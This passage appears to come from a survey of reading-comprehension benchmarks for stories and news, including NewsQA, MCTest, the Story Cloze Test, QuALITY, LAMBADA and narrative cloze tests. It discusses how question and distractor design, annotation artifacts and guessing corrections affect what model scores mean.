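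Causes and conditions are harder to separate. The brother's departure with the key was only a condition for the smashed window, because without the flood the farmer could have waited for him. An annotator who takes the flood for granted might call the departure a cause. The ESTER annotators sometimes disagreed about this, but overall agreement on the five relations was substantial (Fleiss's kappa 0.79).

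Every answer had to be a phrase from the passage that contained an event. The best generative model of 2021, UnifiedQA-large, put a correct event first in 83.5 percent of its answers, and two of the authors did so every time on a sample of 100 questions. But the model gave the exact set of reference answers for only 22 percent of the questions, and the two authors for only 36 percent. The authors' low score suggests that exact match measures whether readers choose the same phrases more than whether they understand the passage.

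The design of these three benchmarks leaves little room for character. HiEve includes only links between events, TORQUE allows only events as answers, and ESTER requires an event in both the question and the answer. A "why" question in ESTER can touch on a motive, but an unstated feeling such as Jon's guilt can't be the answer. The text adds to this bias, since the most common events in TORQUE include reporting verbs such as "say" and "announce". Habit probably plays a part too, because TORQUE and ESTER both took their passages from TempEval-3, a 2013 competition on events and time that gave researchers interested in events a ready supply of news. Of the three news datasets that Sang and colleagues list, HiEve and TORQUE cover only events, and CompRes covers only functional structure.

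### NewsQA and questions from a summary

Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) let people ask about anything in the news. Their dataset, *NewsQA*, has 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles. People's names make up 15 percent of the answers, but a name identifies a person without describing them.

The people who wrote the questions saw only an article's headline and a few summary points, and had to ask about something they would like to know. Other workers then read the full article and marked the answer or reported that there was none. A third group settled cases where the answers differed. After that, at least two people agreed on the answer to 86 percent of the questions.

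NewsQA's question writers could not see the articles, so that they wouldn't just reword a sentence as a question. The NewsQA team tested this with a simple program that picks the sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question. It found the right sentence for 79 percent of the questions in SQuAD, whose writers could see the text, but for only 35 percent in NewsQA. NewsQA's longer articles don't explain the whole difference, because the program still did much better on SQuAD after the team joined its texts together to make them longer. In a hand-checked sample, a third of the NewsQA questions still needed only word matching. About 34 percent required an inference or a combination of several sentences, compared with 20.5 percent in SQuAD.

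NewsQA's question writers couldn't see the articles, and about 9.5 percent of their questions have no answer in the text. These questions can test whether a model declines to answer when the text is insufficient, but they can also be unfair. In one example, the question is whose mother is moving to the White House. The article names Barack Obama's mother-in-law but never mentions Michelle Obama, so the annotators marked the information as insufficient, although readers who followed American politics at the time would have known the answer. MCTest, a set of 660 children's stories, avoids this problem by using fiction, so that the answer has to come from the text.

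People found NewsQA harder than SQuAD. Their answers had a word overlap of 0.69 with the reference answers on NewsQA, compared with 0.81 for the same people on SQuAD. The best systems of 2016 scored about 0.50 on NewsQA.

With fiction, writing questions from a summary saves even more time. NarrativeQA's crowd workers used plot summaries, so they didn't have to read whole novels first. But whoever wrote the summary has already decided what matters. Suppose the goat story were summarized as "A woman rescues her goats from a flood after her brother leaves with the key." A question writer would probably ask how the woman rescued the goats, which is a good question, but wouldn't know to ask about the mended window. The question writer might also ask why the brother took the key, as if he had done it on purpose.

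Summaries usually put events in chronological order and state motives that the story only suggests. Questions based on them therefore favour the main plot and may give away an inference the reader was supposed to make ("Why does Jon feel guilty?"). Summaries can be a good source of questions with global scope, but somebody still has to check those questions against the full story. Questions about setting or narration are better written from the text itself.

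### Matching a source to an element

The following procedure starts from what the test maker wants to measure.

1. Write a few sample questions with reference answers for the target element, and decide whether they should have local or global scope.
2. Choose a likely source. News suits relations between events, and everyday accounts suit knowledge of routines. For motives and feelings, start with children's tales, or with novels if the characters should change over time. Scripts are best for what people mean by what they say. Historical setting needs a novel or another long text, and functional structure needs a complete story, because an excerpt may stop before the resolution.
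3. Read ten texts from that source and try to write the same kind of question for each. If most of them don't allow it, change the source before hiring annotators.
4. Look for places where the text gives the answer away, such as a stage direction that names the location. Remove them or ask about something else.
5. Find out who owns the texts, and ask current models about them without showing them. A model that already knows the plot can't provide a fair test of reading.
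6. Estimate the reading time per question. If it is too high, use shorter complete stories before resorting to excerpts or summaries.
7. Test the same element in a second kind of source. A model may recognise jealousy in a fairy tale that names the feeling and miss it in a script where Chandler says he is only upset for Joey.

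## Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice item consists of a question, a correct option and one or more wrong options, called distractors. The distractors matter as much as the question, because differences between the options may let a program choose correctly without using the story.

The table gives two sets of options for the same question about the goat story, "Why could Ilse not open the barn?"

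| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Jon left with the key in the coat. | Jon left with the key in the coat. |
| Distractor | The hinges were rusty. | She broke the window. |
| Distractor | A snowdrift was in the way. | She let the goats out. |
| Distractor | She had hurt her wrist. | Jon mended the window. |

In the first set, the story contains "Jon", "left", "key" and "coat" but doesn't mention hinges, snowdrifts or wrists. A program that counts shared words will get the item right without using any information about what keys do.

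The distractors in the second set all describe things that happen in the story. Two of them come from the sentence saying Ilse could not open the barn, so a program that looks for the sentence most like the question would probably pick one of those. To reject them, a reader has to know that Ilse broke the window and freed the goats because the barn was shut, so the item now tests cause and the order of events.

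The item is still flawed because people who had never read the story would choose the key, since a missing key is the usual reason someone can't open a door. A closed-book test, which hides the story, would reveal this. Replacing one distractor with "Ilse dropped the key in the river" would help, because that would also explain the shut barn but is false. "The river rose" would be a bad distractor, because a reader could reasonably argue that the water held the door shut, giving the item two right answers.

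### Correcting for guessing

Suppose that a reader knows the answers to a share s of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. With k options per item, the expected share of correct answers is p = s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the usual correction for guessing:

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If a program scores 70 percent on questions with two options, its score corrected for guessing is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 40 percent. With four options it is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60 percent. The correction makes scores easier to compare across tests with different numbers of options, but it doesn't change the ranking of programs on any one test.

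The formula's weak point is its assumption that guesses are random across all the options. A program that could always rule out two of four options without reading the story, and guessed at random between the other two, would average 50 percent. The formula would adjust this to 33 percent instead of zero.

### MCTest: 660 stories for children

*MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) contains 660 stories of roughly 150 to 300 words, each with four questions and four options per question, all written by paid crowd workers. Apart from names, the workers could use only words from a list of about 8,000 that a seven-year-old is likely to know. They marked whether answering each question required one sentence of the story or several, and at least two questions per story had to require several. The whole process cost about a dollar per question.

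The workers also had to include words from the story in their distractors. For the second batch, of 500 stories, a program enforced this by requiring at least two wrong answers to appear in the story if the correct one did. This prevents anyone from finding the answer by picking the only option that appears in the story, but it doesn't make the distractors plausible. For example, the options for a question about the name of a troublesome turtle are Fries, Pudding, James and Jane. All four words are in the story, but only James and Jane are likely names.

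Another item about the same turtle asks what he did after he ordered the fries. The correct option is that he went home without paying. One distractor is that he made up his mind to be a better turtle, which he also did, about a month later. Most readers will see which answer the writer meant, but a distractor that is true of the story can easily become a second correct answer.

Human raters answered 97 to 98 percent of the questions correctly, after the team excluded the few who scored below 80 percent. The team's simplest programs chose the option whose words, together with those of the question, best matched some stretch of the story, and the better version also considered the distance between words. On the test questions from the first 160 stories, this version got 76 percent of the one-sentence questions right but only 58 percent of the others. On the whole second batch, the figures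 were 60 and 56 percent. The writers' labels therefore barely predict how hard a question in the second batch is for word matching, perhaps because the stricter rule on distractors removed many of the easy one-sentence questions.

The benchmark's website, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, lists results up to 2016, when the best system scored 71.0 percent on the second batch. The scoring method recommended there gives partial credit for ties. If a program ranks three options equally and one is correct, it gets a third of a point, so its score doesn't depend on breaking ties at random.

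### The Story Cloze Test

*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced ROCStories, a collection of about 50,000 five-sentence stories, and the Story Cloze Test, which is based on it. In the test, a program reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one item, Karen's new roommate invites her to a concert, Karen happily agrees and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate", and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate."

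Crowd workers wrote a right and a wrong ending for each of 13,500 story openings. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and make sense on their own. Three other workers then rated each completed story, and the team kept only the 3,742 items on which all three accepted the right ending and none fully accepted the wrong one. People scored 100 percent on these items, as one would expect after this filtering.

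Mostafazadeh and colleagues knew that the endings might give the answer away. One of their programs ignored the story and picked the ending whose main event got more search-engine hits, on the assumption that more common events, such as nourishing flowers rather than poisoning them, were more likely to be correct. It scored 52.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for always choosing the first option. The best of their other programs, a neural network trained on ROCStories, scored only 58.5 percent. The test therefore seemed hard, and the endings alone did not seem to give the answer away.

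A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, scored 72.4 percent with a program that had no access to the stories. The program, a simple statistical classifier called a logistic regression, used the length of an ending, short word sequences and four-character sequences. The team replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the word sequences with their parts of speech, so these sequences captured style more than content. They trained the classifier on the validation set. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) explains that many teams did this because the official training stories had no wrong endings.

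The right endings were slightly longer than the wrong ones (8.75 words on average, compared with 8.47) and contained more pronouns and exclamation marks. The wrong ones used more negative words, such as "hates". The same person wrote both endings of each pair, so differences between writers couldn't explain the result. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that people write differently when they have to make a story incoherent. They could also distinguish the right endings from the original fifth sentences of other stories 68.5 percent of the time (chance was 50 percent), although both kinds of ending were coherent. Apparently people also write differently when they finish someone else's story rather than their own.

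A language model that used the stories scored 67.7 percent, while the style classifier, which did not use them, scored 72.4 percent. Combining the two gave 75.2 percent, the best result at the time, but only 2.8 points better than the classifier alone. The correction for guessing does not fix this problem, because it turns the classifier's score into 45 percent, as if the classifier had understood almost half of the stories.

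Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, set out to repair the test. (Mostafazadeh was on this team too.) They found that the wrong endings had a less positive tone and more negations, and even that pizza turned up in them more often, perhaps because it is the first thing a writer thinks of when replacing an object. They then collected new stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings:

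- Workers wrote both endings, as before, but had to keep them on the same subject, similar in tone and within two words of each other in length.
- Workers changed the original last sentence so that the story stopped making sense. They could alter its length by at most three words and couldn't simply insert "not".

Sharma and colleagues built their own endings-only classifier, which scored 71.5 percent on the old test. It scored 70.9 percent on endings from the first method and 69.5 percent on those from the second, so the new instructions made little difference. After another round of human checks, it scored 64.4 percent on the finished version, which is an improvement but still well above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

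The revision lowered the score of cogcomp, then the leading system, much more, from 77.6 to 60.8 percent, which was below the classifier that ignored the stories. Cogcomp used sequences of events, changes in sentiment and consistency of topic. Sharma's team think it had picked up the old biases because these features, which seemed to reflect story comprehension, also covered the endings. A simple program that compared the meanings of the words in the ending with those in the story rose from 53.9 to 59.4 percent. The rewritten endings may have contained more words unrelated to the story, which would be a new clue.

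The original search-engine check failed because it could detect only one kind of clue. Before publishing a test, its maker should also train a classifier on the options alone and test it on new items.

### MCScript: questions written without the story

For *MCScript*, Ostermann, Modi and colleagues (2018) wanted questions about everyday activities that required common sense. They showed crowd workers only the name of an activity, such as eating in a restaurant, and asked for questions that would fit any account of it. In earlier attempts, questions written with the text in view stayed too close to its wording, and most questions written about one account made no sense when paired with another account of the same activity.

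Other workers judged whether each question could be answered for a particular text and, if so, wrote one right and one wrong answer. The finished dataset has 13,939 two-option questions on about 2,100 texts. Of these questions, 27.4 percent require common sense because the answer isn't in the text.

The team had several candidate answers for each question. They used the right answer that shared the fewest words with the text as the correct option. Many of the wrong answers were implausible, so they couldn't choose distractors by word overlap and instead used the wrong answer that the most workers had thought of. Frequency is a sensible test of plausibility, since an error that several people think of independently is probably a natural one.

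Two annotators agreed with the reference answers 98.2 percent of the time. A program that chose the option with more words from the text scored 54.4 percent. The paper reports that this program scored 41.8 percent on questions that the text answers and 59.0 percent on common-sense questions, but these figures match the overall score only if they are swapped. In either case, choosing the option with fewer words from the text would have scored higher on one kind of question, so the measure against word matching had introduced another clue to the answer.

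The best program, a neural network called the attentive reader, scored 72.0 percent. It did better on the common-sense questions (75.2 percent) than on those that the text answers (70.9 percent). Ostermann's team suggest that it had memorised typical answers. For example, one question asks whether a shower took a few minutes or a few hours, which can be answered without reading the text. Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019) collected about 20,000 more questions for *MCScript2.0* and raised the share that requires common sense to half. This makes it more important to check how many can be guessed.

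### QuALITY: readers against the clock

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) uses much longer texts, averaging about 5,000 tokens. Three quarters of the 6,737 questions are about fiction, mostly science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and the rest are about magazine articles and other nonfiction. The team hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read each text in full before writing ten questions about it, with four options each.

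Two groups of readers then tried the questions. Readers in the timed group saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Readers in the untimed group had no time limit, and they also judged whether the question had a single best answer and named the best distractor. The team dropped a question if the untimed readers didn't reach a majority on the answer or found it unclear. If most of the timed readers got a question wrong, it went into a "hard" subset and its writer earned a bonus. About half of the final questions are in this subset.

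Because the timed readers saw the options before the text, the procedure also catches some questions that people can guess, and it rewards writers for good distractors. For example, one question asks why a man called Syme accepted a mission with Tate, and gives four motives that could each fit a character in a science fiction story: he needed a way back to Earth, expected a reward, respected Tate, or had no plan for his life.

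This care was expensive, at $9.10 per question. People scored 93.5 percent overall and 89.1 percent on the hard subset. The best model, DeBERTaV3-large, scored 55.4 percent overall with excerpts from the text. Choosing the option with the most words from the text scored only 26.6 percent, barely above chance, so word matching was no longer a problem. But with only the question and options, the same model still scored 43.3 percent overall and 38.2 percent on the hard subset, so the excerpts had improved its overall score by just 12 points.

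*L-Eval* (2023), which reused some of the stories, reports that most of the questions can be answered from a few extracted paragraphs and that some questions contained annotation errors. Both problems also limit what a high score means.

The table compares the four tests, using results from the papers that introduced them. For MCTest, the number of items covers all 660 stories, but the percentages are for the 500-story batch. The best program on that batch combined word matching with a system that judges whether a statement follows from a text.

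| Test | Items | Options | People | Best program | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (2013) | 2,640 | 4 | 96.9% | 60.8% | 48% |
| Story Cloze Test (2016) | 3,742 | 2 | 100% | 58.5% | 17% |
| MCScript (2018) | 13,939 | 2 | 98.2% | 72.0% | 44% |
| QuALITY (2021) | 6,737 | 4 | 93.5% | 55.4% | 41% |

The Story Cloze Test looks slightly easier than QuALITY on uncorrected scores but much harder on corrected ones. Neither comparison accounts for clues to the answer in the options.

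### Choosing an option without the question

Models can often answer newer tests from the options alone, too. *HellaSwag*, a 2019 benchmark in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short everyday scene, closely resembles the Story Cloze Test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained on only the options chose correctly 87 percent of the time. On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, it reached 93 percent, even though models that were only prompted with the options did worse there than on HellaSwag. Prompting is therefore too weak a check for this problem. Adding options doesn't solve it either. On MMMU Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, the score was 51 percent without the image or the question.

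The same paper suggests that these clues get worse when language models write the options. This is a concern for story tests, because distractors are the most tedious part of an item to write and the part test makers are most tempted to delegate to a model.

Models can also use the options in more sophisticated ways. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options from ARC, a set of school science questions. Some inferred the missing question. Others relied on one option being more specific than the rest, which is a flaw in the item. Inferring the question takes knowledge, so a correct answer without the question doesn't prove that the item is badly written. In a story test, though, both strategies are a problem because the model hasn't used the story.

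*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed items, gives another reason to separate these cases. Models did much better on items they could answer from the options alone. But they did slightly worse on items the toolkit flagged for shortcuts, by a majority vote of three models, than on other items. Deleting every item that a model can answer from its options could therefore remove many sound but easy items.

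*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) questions whether random guessing is the right baseline for language models. One could replace 1/k in the correction with the score from the options alone. For DeBERTaV3-large on QuALITY, this would give (0.554 − 0.433)/(1 − 0.433), or 21 percent instead of 41. But this probably underrates some models, since a model that could exploit the options may not do so when it also has the question and the story. It seems best to report both scores so readers can see the gap.

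The main argument for keeping multiple choice is that scoring takes almost no effort and two laboratories will always agree on whether an answer is correct. Pang's team chose the format because automatic scores for free answers often misjudge their quality. Multiple choice also makes some questions of interpretation easier to grade. Readers could give many acceptable reasons for Jon's silence about the key, but a test maker can offer one of them beside three that don't fit the story. The drawback is that recognising a good explanation is easier than thinking of one. Some test makers keep the exact scoring but change the design. NovelQA has both multiple-choice and free-answer versions of its questions, and NoCha pairs a true claim about a novel with a similar false one.

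### Where current models stand

On QuALITY, the best system that Tian and colleagues tested with GPT-5.5 in June 2026 scored 86.2 percent, or 82 percent after correction for guessing, and the worst scored 64.2 percent. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, reached 83.4 percent. These systems give the model retrieved passages instead of the full text, so GPT-5.5 might do better if it read everything, and 86.2 percent is best treated as a minimum for the models of late 2026.

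Tian's team also report that at least one of five attempts was correct on 92.3 percent of the questions. Five random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 76 percent of the time, so this result is less impressive than its closeness to the human score suggests. There is also some risk of contamination, because the team used 2,523 questions, exactly the number in QuALITY's training set, whose answers are public.

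The Story Cloze Test now serves mainly to study small models. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) used a multilingual version to test the effect of disabling parts of a model that respond strongly to stories. Disabling these parts made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B worse at choosing endings, more so than disabling random parts did, and had no comparable effect on science questions. This suggests that the models use something specific to narrative when they choose an ending. However, many of the disabled parts respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences, so the models may have done worse partly because they could no longer use the stylistic clues that Schwartz's team found.

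Scores on MCTest and MCScript from the 2010s are of very little use for judging today's models. A model that correctly answers 86 percent of the questions on texts of about 4,000 words would probably do well on a 200-word story.

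## Filling in missing words and names

A cloze item doesn't need a question writer, because the reference answer is whatever the test maker removed from the story. Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. The traditional version deletes every nth word. Makers of tests for machines usually delete a particular kind of word instead, because the kind of word determines what the item tests. They also decide whether to offer a list of candidates, and most accept only the original word.

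Here are four gaps in the goat story.

| Missing item | Text with the gap | Answer | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | Ilse locked the goats ___ the barn. | in | Ordinary English |
| Noun | At dusk Jon found the ___ in the coat. | key | The first sentence, where Ilse puts the key there |
| Name | At dusk ___ found the key in the coat. | Jon | Who had the coat by then |
| Event | Ilse could not open the barn, so she ___ and let the goats out. | broke its window | The locked barn and the later repair |

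A reader can fill in the preposition without knowing this story, but needs the story to fill in the noun, because "letter" or "hole" would fit the sentence equally well. Filling in the name requires knowing something about a character, but only who had what. Still, picking the most frequent name in the rest of the story or the last name before the gap would give the wrong answer, since both are Ilse.

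The missing event has global scope, because a reader might think Ilse took the door off its hinges until the last sentence reveals that the window needed mending. But "smashed a pane" would be as good an answer as "broke its window", and a program that accepts only the original words would reject it. Functional structure is even harder to test. If "the river rose" were missing, a reader could supply any event that makes the locked barn urgent, such as a fire. Larger gaps test understanding of the plot more directly but are harder to mark, which helps explain why most cloze tests remove single words.

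### The Children's Book Test

In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) compared four kinds of missing word. They split 108 children's books from Project Gutenberg into passages of 21 consecutive sentences. The first 20 sentences are the context, and a program removes a name, common noun, verb or preposition from the last. The reader chooses the missing word from ten that appear in the passage, normally all of the same kind.

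In one item, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper dislikes female teachers and will make trouble for her. Cropper then drives her home and is charming. The last sentence reads "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." To answer "Baxter", a reader has to remember who gave the warning. The list of candidates is weaker, because only Baxter and Cropper can follow "Mr." The passage has too few names, so the program filled the list with words such as "fingers" and "spite".

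The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 2015. Fifteen native speakers answered a tenth of the test questions. The LSTM is a neural network that reads one word at a time, and the memory network compares the words around the gap with those around each mention of a candidate answer.

| Reader | Names | Nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, last sentence only | 52.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 |
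| People, all 21 sentences | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| LSTM, last sentence only | 40.8 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| LSTM, all 21 sentences | 41.8 | 56.0 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Memory network | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

The context added 30 points to people's scores on names and 17 on nouns, but only 3 on prepositions. Hill and colleagues call the context unimportant for verbs too, although it added 11 points there. The LSTM hardly used the context, yet it beat people on prepositions. Hill's team suspect that several prepositions often fit and that people sometimes choose the less common one, which would mean that people lose points for good answers.

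An overall score would have hidden this. Averaged over the four classes, the LSTM with context scores 65 percent and the memory network 67, although they are 25 points apart on names. Even the memory network's score on names is weak evidence of comprehension, because the network used only five words around each mention of a candidate.

A program can produce such items in any quantity. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, used the same method to build BookTest, which has 14.1 million training items on names and nouns from more than 10,000 books. Training on BookTest raised their system's best scores on the Children's Book Test from 71.0 to 78.4 percent for names and from 68.9 to 83.7 percent for nouns. Other teams, using the old training data, had gained at most 2.1 points by improving the system's design.

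The score for nouns was higher than the human score of 81.6 percent. Bajgar's team then gave ten colleagues, none of them native speakers, 100 questions that the system had got wrong. They correctly answered 66 percent of the name questions and 82 percent of the noun questions. They had unlimited time and knew that a machine had failed these questions, which may have made them try harder than Hill's volunteers. Still, a system can evidently exceed the average human score while failing questions that most people can answer.

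### CNN/Daily Mail: names replaced by codes

CNN and the *Daily Mail* publish a few bullet points with each article on their websites. In 2015, Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind removed one name from each bullet point and asked models to fill it in, creating more than a million items. They also replaced every name with a code so that a model couldn't answer using outside information about famous people.

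*A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) gives an example about a television host, coded as "ent212", who allegedly hit a producer. The task is to fill in the name of the producer, who will not press charges. The article's first sentence reports his decision without naming him, and his code, "ent193", appears in the next sentence. A reader has to connect the two sentences, but a program can just look for a code that follows the word "producer".

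*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) examined 100 CNN items by hand to see how common such shortcuts were.

| What the item requires | Items | Correct answers by their neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the same words around the gap and the answer | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 | 17 |
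| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Overcoming a mistake in the codes | 8 | 3 |
| Resolving an ambiguous or very hard item | 17 | 1 |

Only two of the 100 sampled items clearly needed more than one sentence to answer. The true share could be as high as about 7 percent, which would still be low. Chen and colleagues thought that people could not confidently answer the 25 items in the last two rows. In some of these, the program that assigned the codes had given the same group two different ones. Their network scored 73.6 percent on the full CNN test, which was already close to the highest score that sound items would allow. The score alone would therefore exaggerate how much machines still had to learn.

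The memory network also performed worse when Hill's team tried the codes on the Children's Book Test, losing 9 points on names, 16 on nouns and 22 on verbs. A name can be a mere label, but replacing a verb such as "broke" with a code removes a meaning that a reader needs. According to *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), the Who-did-What dataset discourages word matching in another way, by taking the passage and the question from two different articles.

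### LAMBADA: gaps that need the passage

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, criticised the Children's Book Test because people could often guess the missing word from the last sentence alone and, in about a fifth of cases, couldn't guess it even with the context. They wanted gaps that were easy to fill, but only with the passage. Their passages average 75 tokens and come from unpublished novels, which a model is less likely to have information about from other sources. The gap is always the last word, and there is no list of candidates.

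The team first removed passages whose last word any of four simple language models considered reasonably likely. The rest went through three steps:

1. One person read the whole passage and had to guess the exact word.
2. A second person had to do the same.
3. Up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them got the word, the team dropped the passage.

About one passage in 25 was kept, which left 10,022 at a cost of $1.24 each. In one of them, Julia tells a man that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to click the shutter. He throws away his cigarette and takes the ___. The missing word is "camera", which doesn't appear in the passage but is the only word that makes sense.

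Most items are less subtle. In more than 80 percent of them, the missing word or a form of it appears earlier in the passage, compared with less than 15 percent before the human filter. Names make up 48 percent of the answers and common nouns 37 percent, but verbs only 8 percent. Common verbs such as "ask" tend to fail the third step because people can guess them from the last sentence alone. The filter therefore made LAMBADA mostly a test of identifying which person or thing the story refers to, although Paperno's team aimed to test broad understanding. A test maker who wants items about events would need a quota for verbs and have to discard even more passages.

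None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested on LAMBADA in 2016 got more than 0.1 percent right, while picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3 percent. The same models could guess up to 22 percent of the last words in unfiltered passages. The team acknowledges that the low scores were partly due to the filter, which had removed passages that similar models could complete easily. The 7.3 percent is more informative, since it shows that the many names don't make the test easy to guess. Later scores also depend on the set-up. *Universal Transformers* (2018) tested LAMBADA both as language modelling, the standard way, and as reading comprehension.

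### Missing events

*Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2008) introduced the narrative cloze, a test that hides a whole event. The test reduces a story to a chain of the things one character does or undergoes, each recorded as a verb and the character's grammatical role. In the goat story, Jon's chain would be borrow, leave, find, say and mend, with Jon as the subject each time. With one event hidden, a program ranks every event in its vocabulary by how well it fits the rest of the chain.

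Their program learned from about a million news articles how often two events involve the same person. It scored a candidate f by adding up its association with each remaining event e:

score(f) = Σ log [ P(e, f) / (P(e) P(f)) ]

The fraction is greater than 1 if the two events share a participant more often than chance would predict. For example, "arrest" and "convict" would raise each other's scores.

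In 740 tests from 69 news stories, a simplified version that ignored grammatical roles ranked the correct verb 1,160th on average among about 9,000 candidates. A program that counted any two verbs in the same article, regardless of who took part, ranked it 1,826th. Following one character clearly helped, but neither program came close to solving the test. Chambers and Jurafsky offered the test only as a way to compare programs and didn't claim that people could solve it.

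Jon's chain leaves out the flood and the broken window because he took no part in them, so nothing in it suggests that he will mend anything. The narrative cloze tests knowledge of what people usually do, and it leaves out most of the story.

Later researchers made the event cloze test worse by automating it. In the original, people extracted the events by hand and counted each only once. In *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, Chambers (2017) found that forms of "said" made up 20 percent of the data in the automated version. In one chain, "said" was five of the ten events, so a program that always guessed it would score 50 percent. If each event were counted once, the same program would score 17 percent.

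This bias also explained why published results contradicted one another. The association score above favours rare events, and it put the right answer among its first 50 guesses only 3.8 percent of the time. When Chambers barred it from guessing rare events, the figure rose to 39.1 percent. He recommends that people choose the events that matter to the story. Two other results support him. In *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* (2020), a language model with 100 guesses found fewer than 2 percent of the missing events once the test concentrated on less frequent ones, such as drinking or paying. *Event Representations with Tensor-based Compositions* (2017) reports very different results on a version curated by hand. (The Story Cloze Test avoids the problem because, despite its name, it is a choice between two endings.)

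### Missing characters

In LiSCU, the reader fills in a character's name that has been blanked out throughout a description, using a summary of the book and a list of the characters in that summary. Brahman, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Let Your Characters Tell Their Story*, collected the summaries and 9,499 character descriptions from online study guides. One description, of a character called Candy, says she adores a man named Mathu because he basically raised her, whereas the summary calls him "virtually her foster father".

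People chose the right character 91.8 percent of the time, by majority vote of three. The best model of 2021, ALBERT-XXL, scored 83.3 percent, and random guessing would score 18.7 percent. ALBERT could take in only 512 tokens at once, about half the length of an average summary, so many items must be solvable from part of a summary. The descriptions also contain clues, since "she" rules out the men and any character the description names can't be the answer. Sang and colleagues class the task as mostly local in their survey because it depends on facts about what characters did over short stretches. It also tests the reading of a summary, whose writer has already worked out what the characters are like.

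*TVSHOWGUESS* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) uses scripts from five television series, including *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. It replaces the names of the main characters in a scene with codes. The reader has to match each code to a character and may use all the earlier scenes.

In one scene from *The Big Bang Theory*, an unnamed speaker asks whether it is okay to invest in a comic book store with "the guys". The speaker could be Leonard or Penny, and a viewer will remember an earlier scene in which Leonard and his friends discussed the investment. Two annotators recorded the kind of evidence that identified each of 318 speakers. They needed earlier scenes for 46 percent of the speakers in *Friends* and 68 percent in *The Big Bang Theory*. They could identify the rest from the scene itself, for instance because another character used the speaker's name.

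One annotator who hadn't watched the seasons being tested identified 98.7 percent of the speakers in a sample from *Friends* and 89.8 percent in one from *The Big Bang Theory*. The best model of 2022 scored 77 and 64 percent on the development sets for the two shows. It had learned how each character talks from earlier scenes during training, but it didn't read those scenes at test time, and it did about 20 points worse when the answer depended on them. TVShowGuess therefore comes closer than the other cloze tests to testing an understanding of what a character is like, and test makers can use its breakdown by evidence to separate the cases that require this understanding from those that only require spotting a name.

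### Prediction and comprehension

Language teachers have argued for decades about the objection that cloze measures how well people predict words, which they can often do without understanding the text. *The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German* lists researchers who consider cloze a dependable measure of global comprehension and others who think it mostly tests single sentences or even less.

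One way to test whether readers must connect sentences to fill the gaps is to shuffle the sentences and see if scores fall. *The Effect of Intersentential Constraints on Cloze Test Performance* describes such an experiment with schoolchildren and adults. But shuffling can miss connections that don't depend on order. If the goat story were shuffled, a reader could still find the sentence in which Jon borrows the coat and fill in his name in the scene at dusk. Hiding the other sentences, as Hill's and Paperno's teams did, is a more direct test.

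By that test, the objection applies to deleted prepositions but not to LAMBADA. Ten people with three guesses each could not fill a LAMBADA gap from the last sentence alone, so anyone who fills it must have used the rest of the passage. Choosing carefully which words to delete can therefore force a reader to connect sentences, but it can't guarantee that a machine connects them as a person would. Repeating a name from three lines earlier may take very little understanding.

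A harder problem is that readers can understand a passage without being able to predict its missing word. The first reader failed to guess the last word in about 85 percent of the passages that Paperno's team tried, but presumably understood most of them well. Readers couldn't predict that Jon would mend the window that night, but they can see why he did. Cloze tests with strict marking have to leave out such moments, which are often what makes a story worth reading.

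The objection is stronger for language models, because developers train them to predict the next word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) treats current models as better at this than people, perhaps because they can remember far more. As models improved, their predictions at first matched human reading behaviour more closely, but later improvements made the match worse. A high cloze score is therefore poor evidence that a model reads as people do, though the model may still understand the story.

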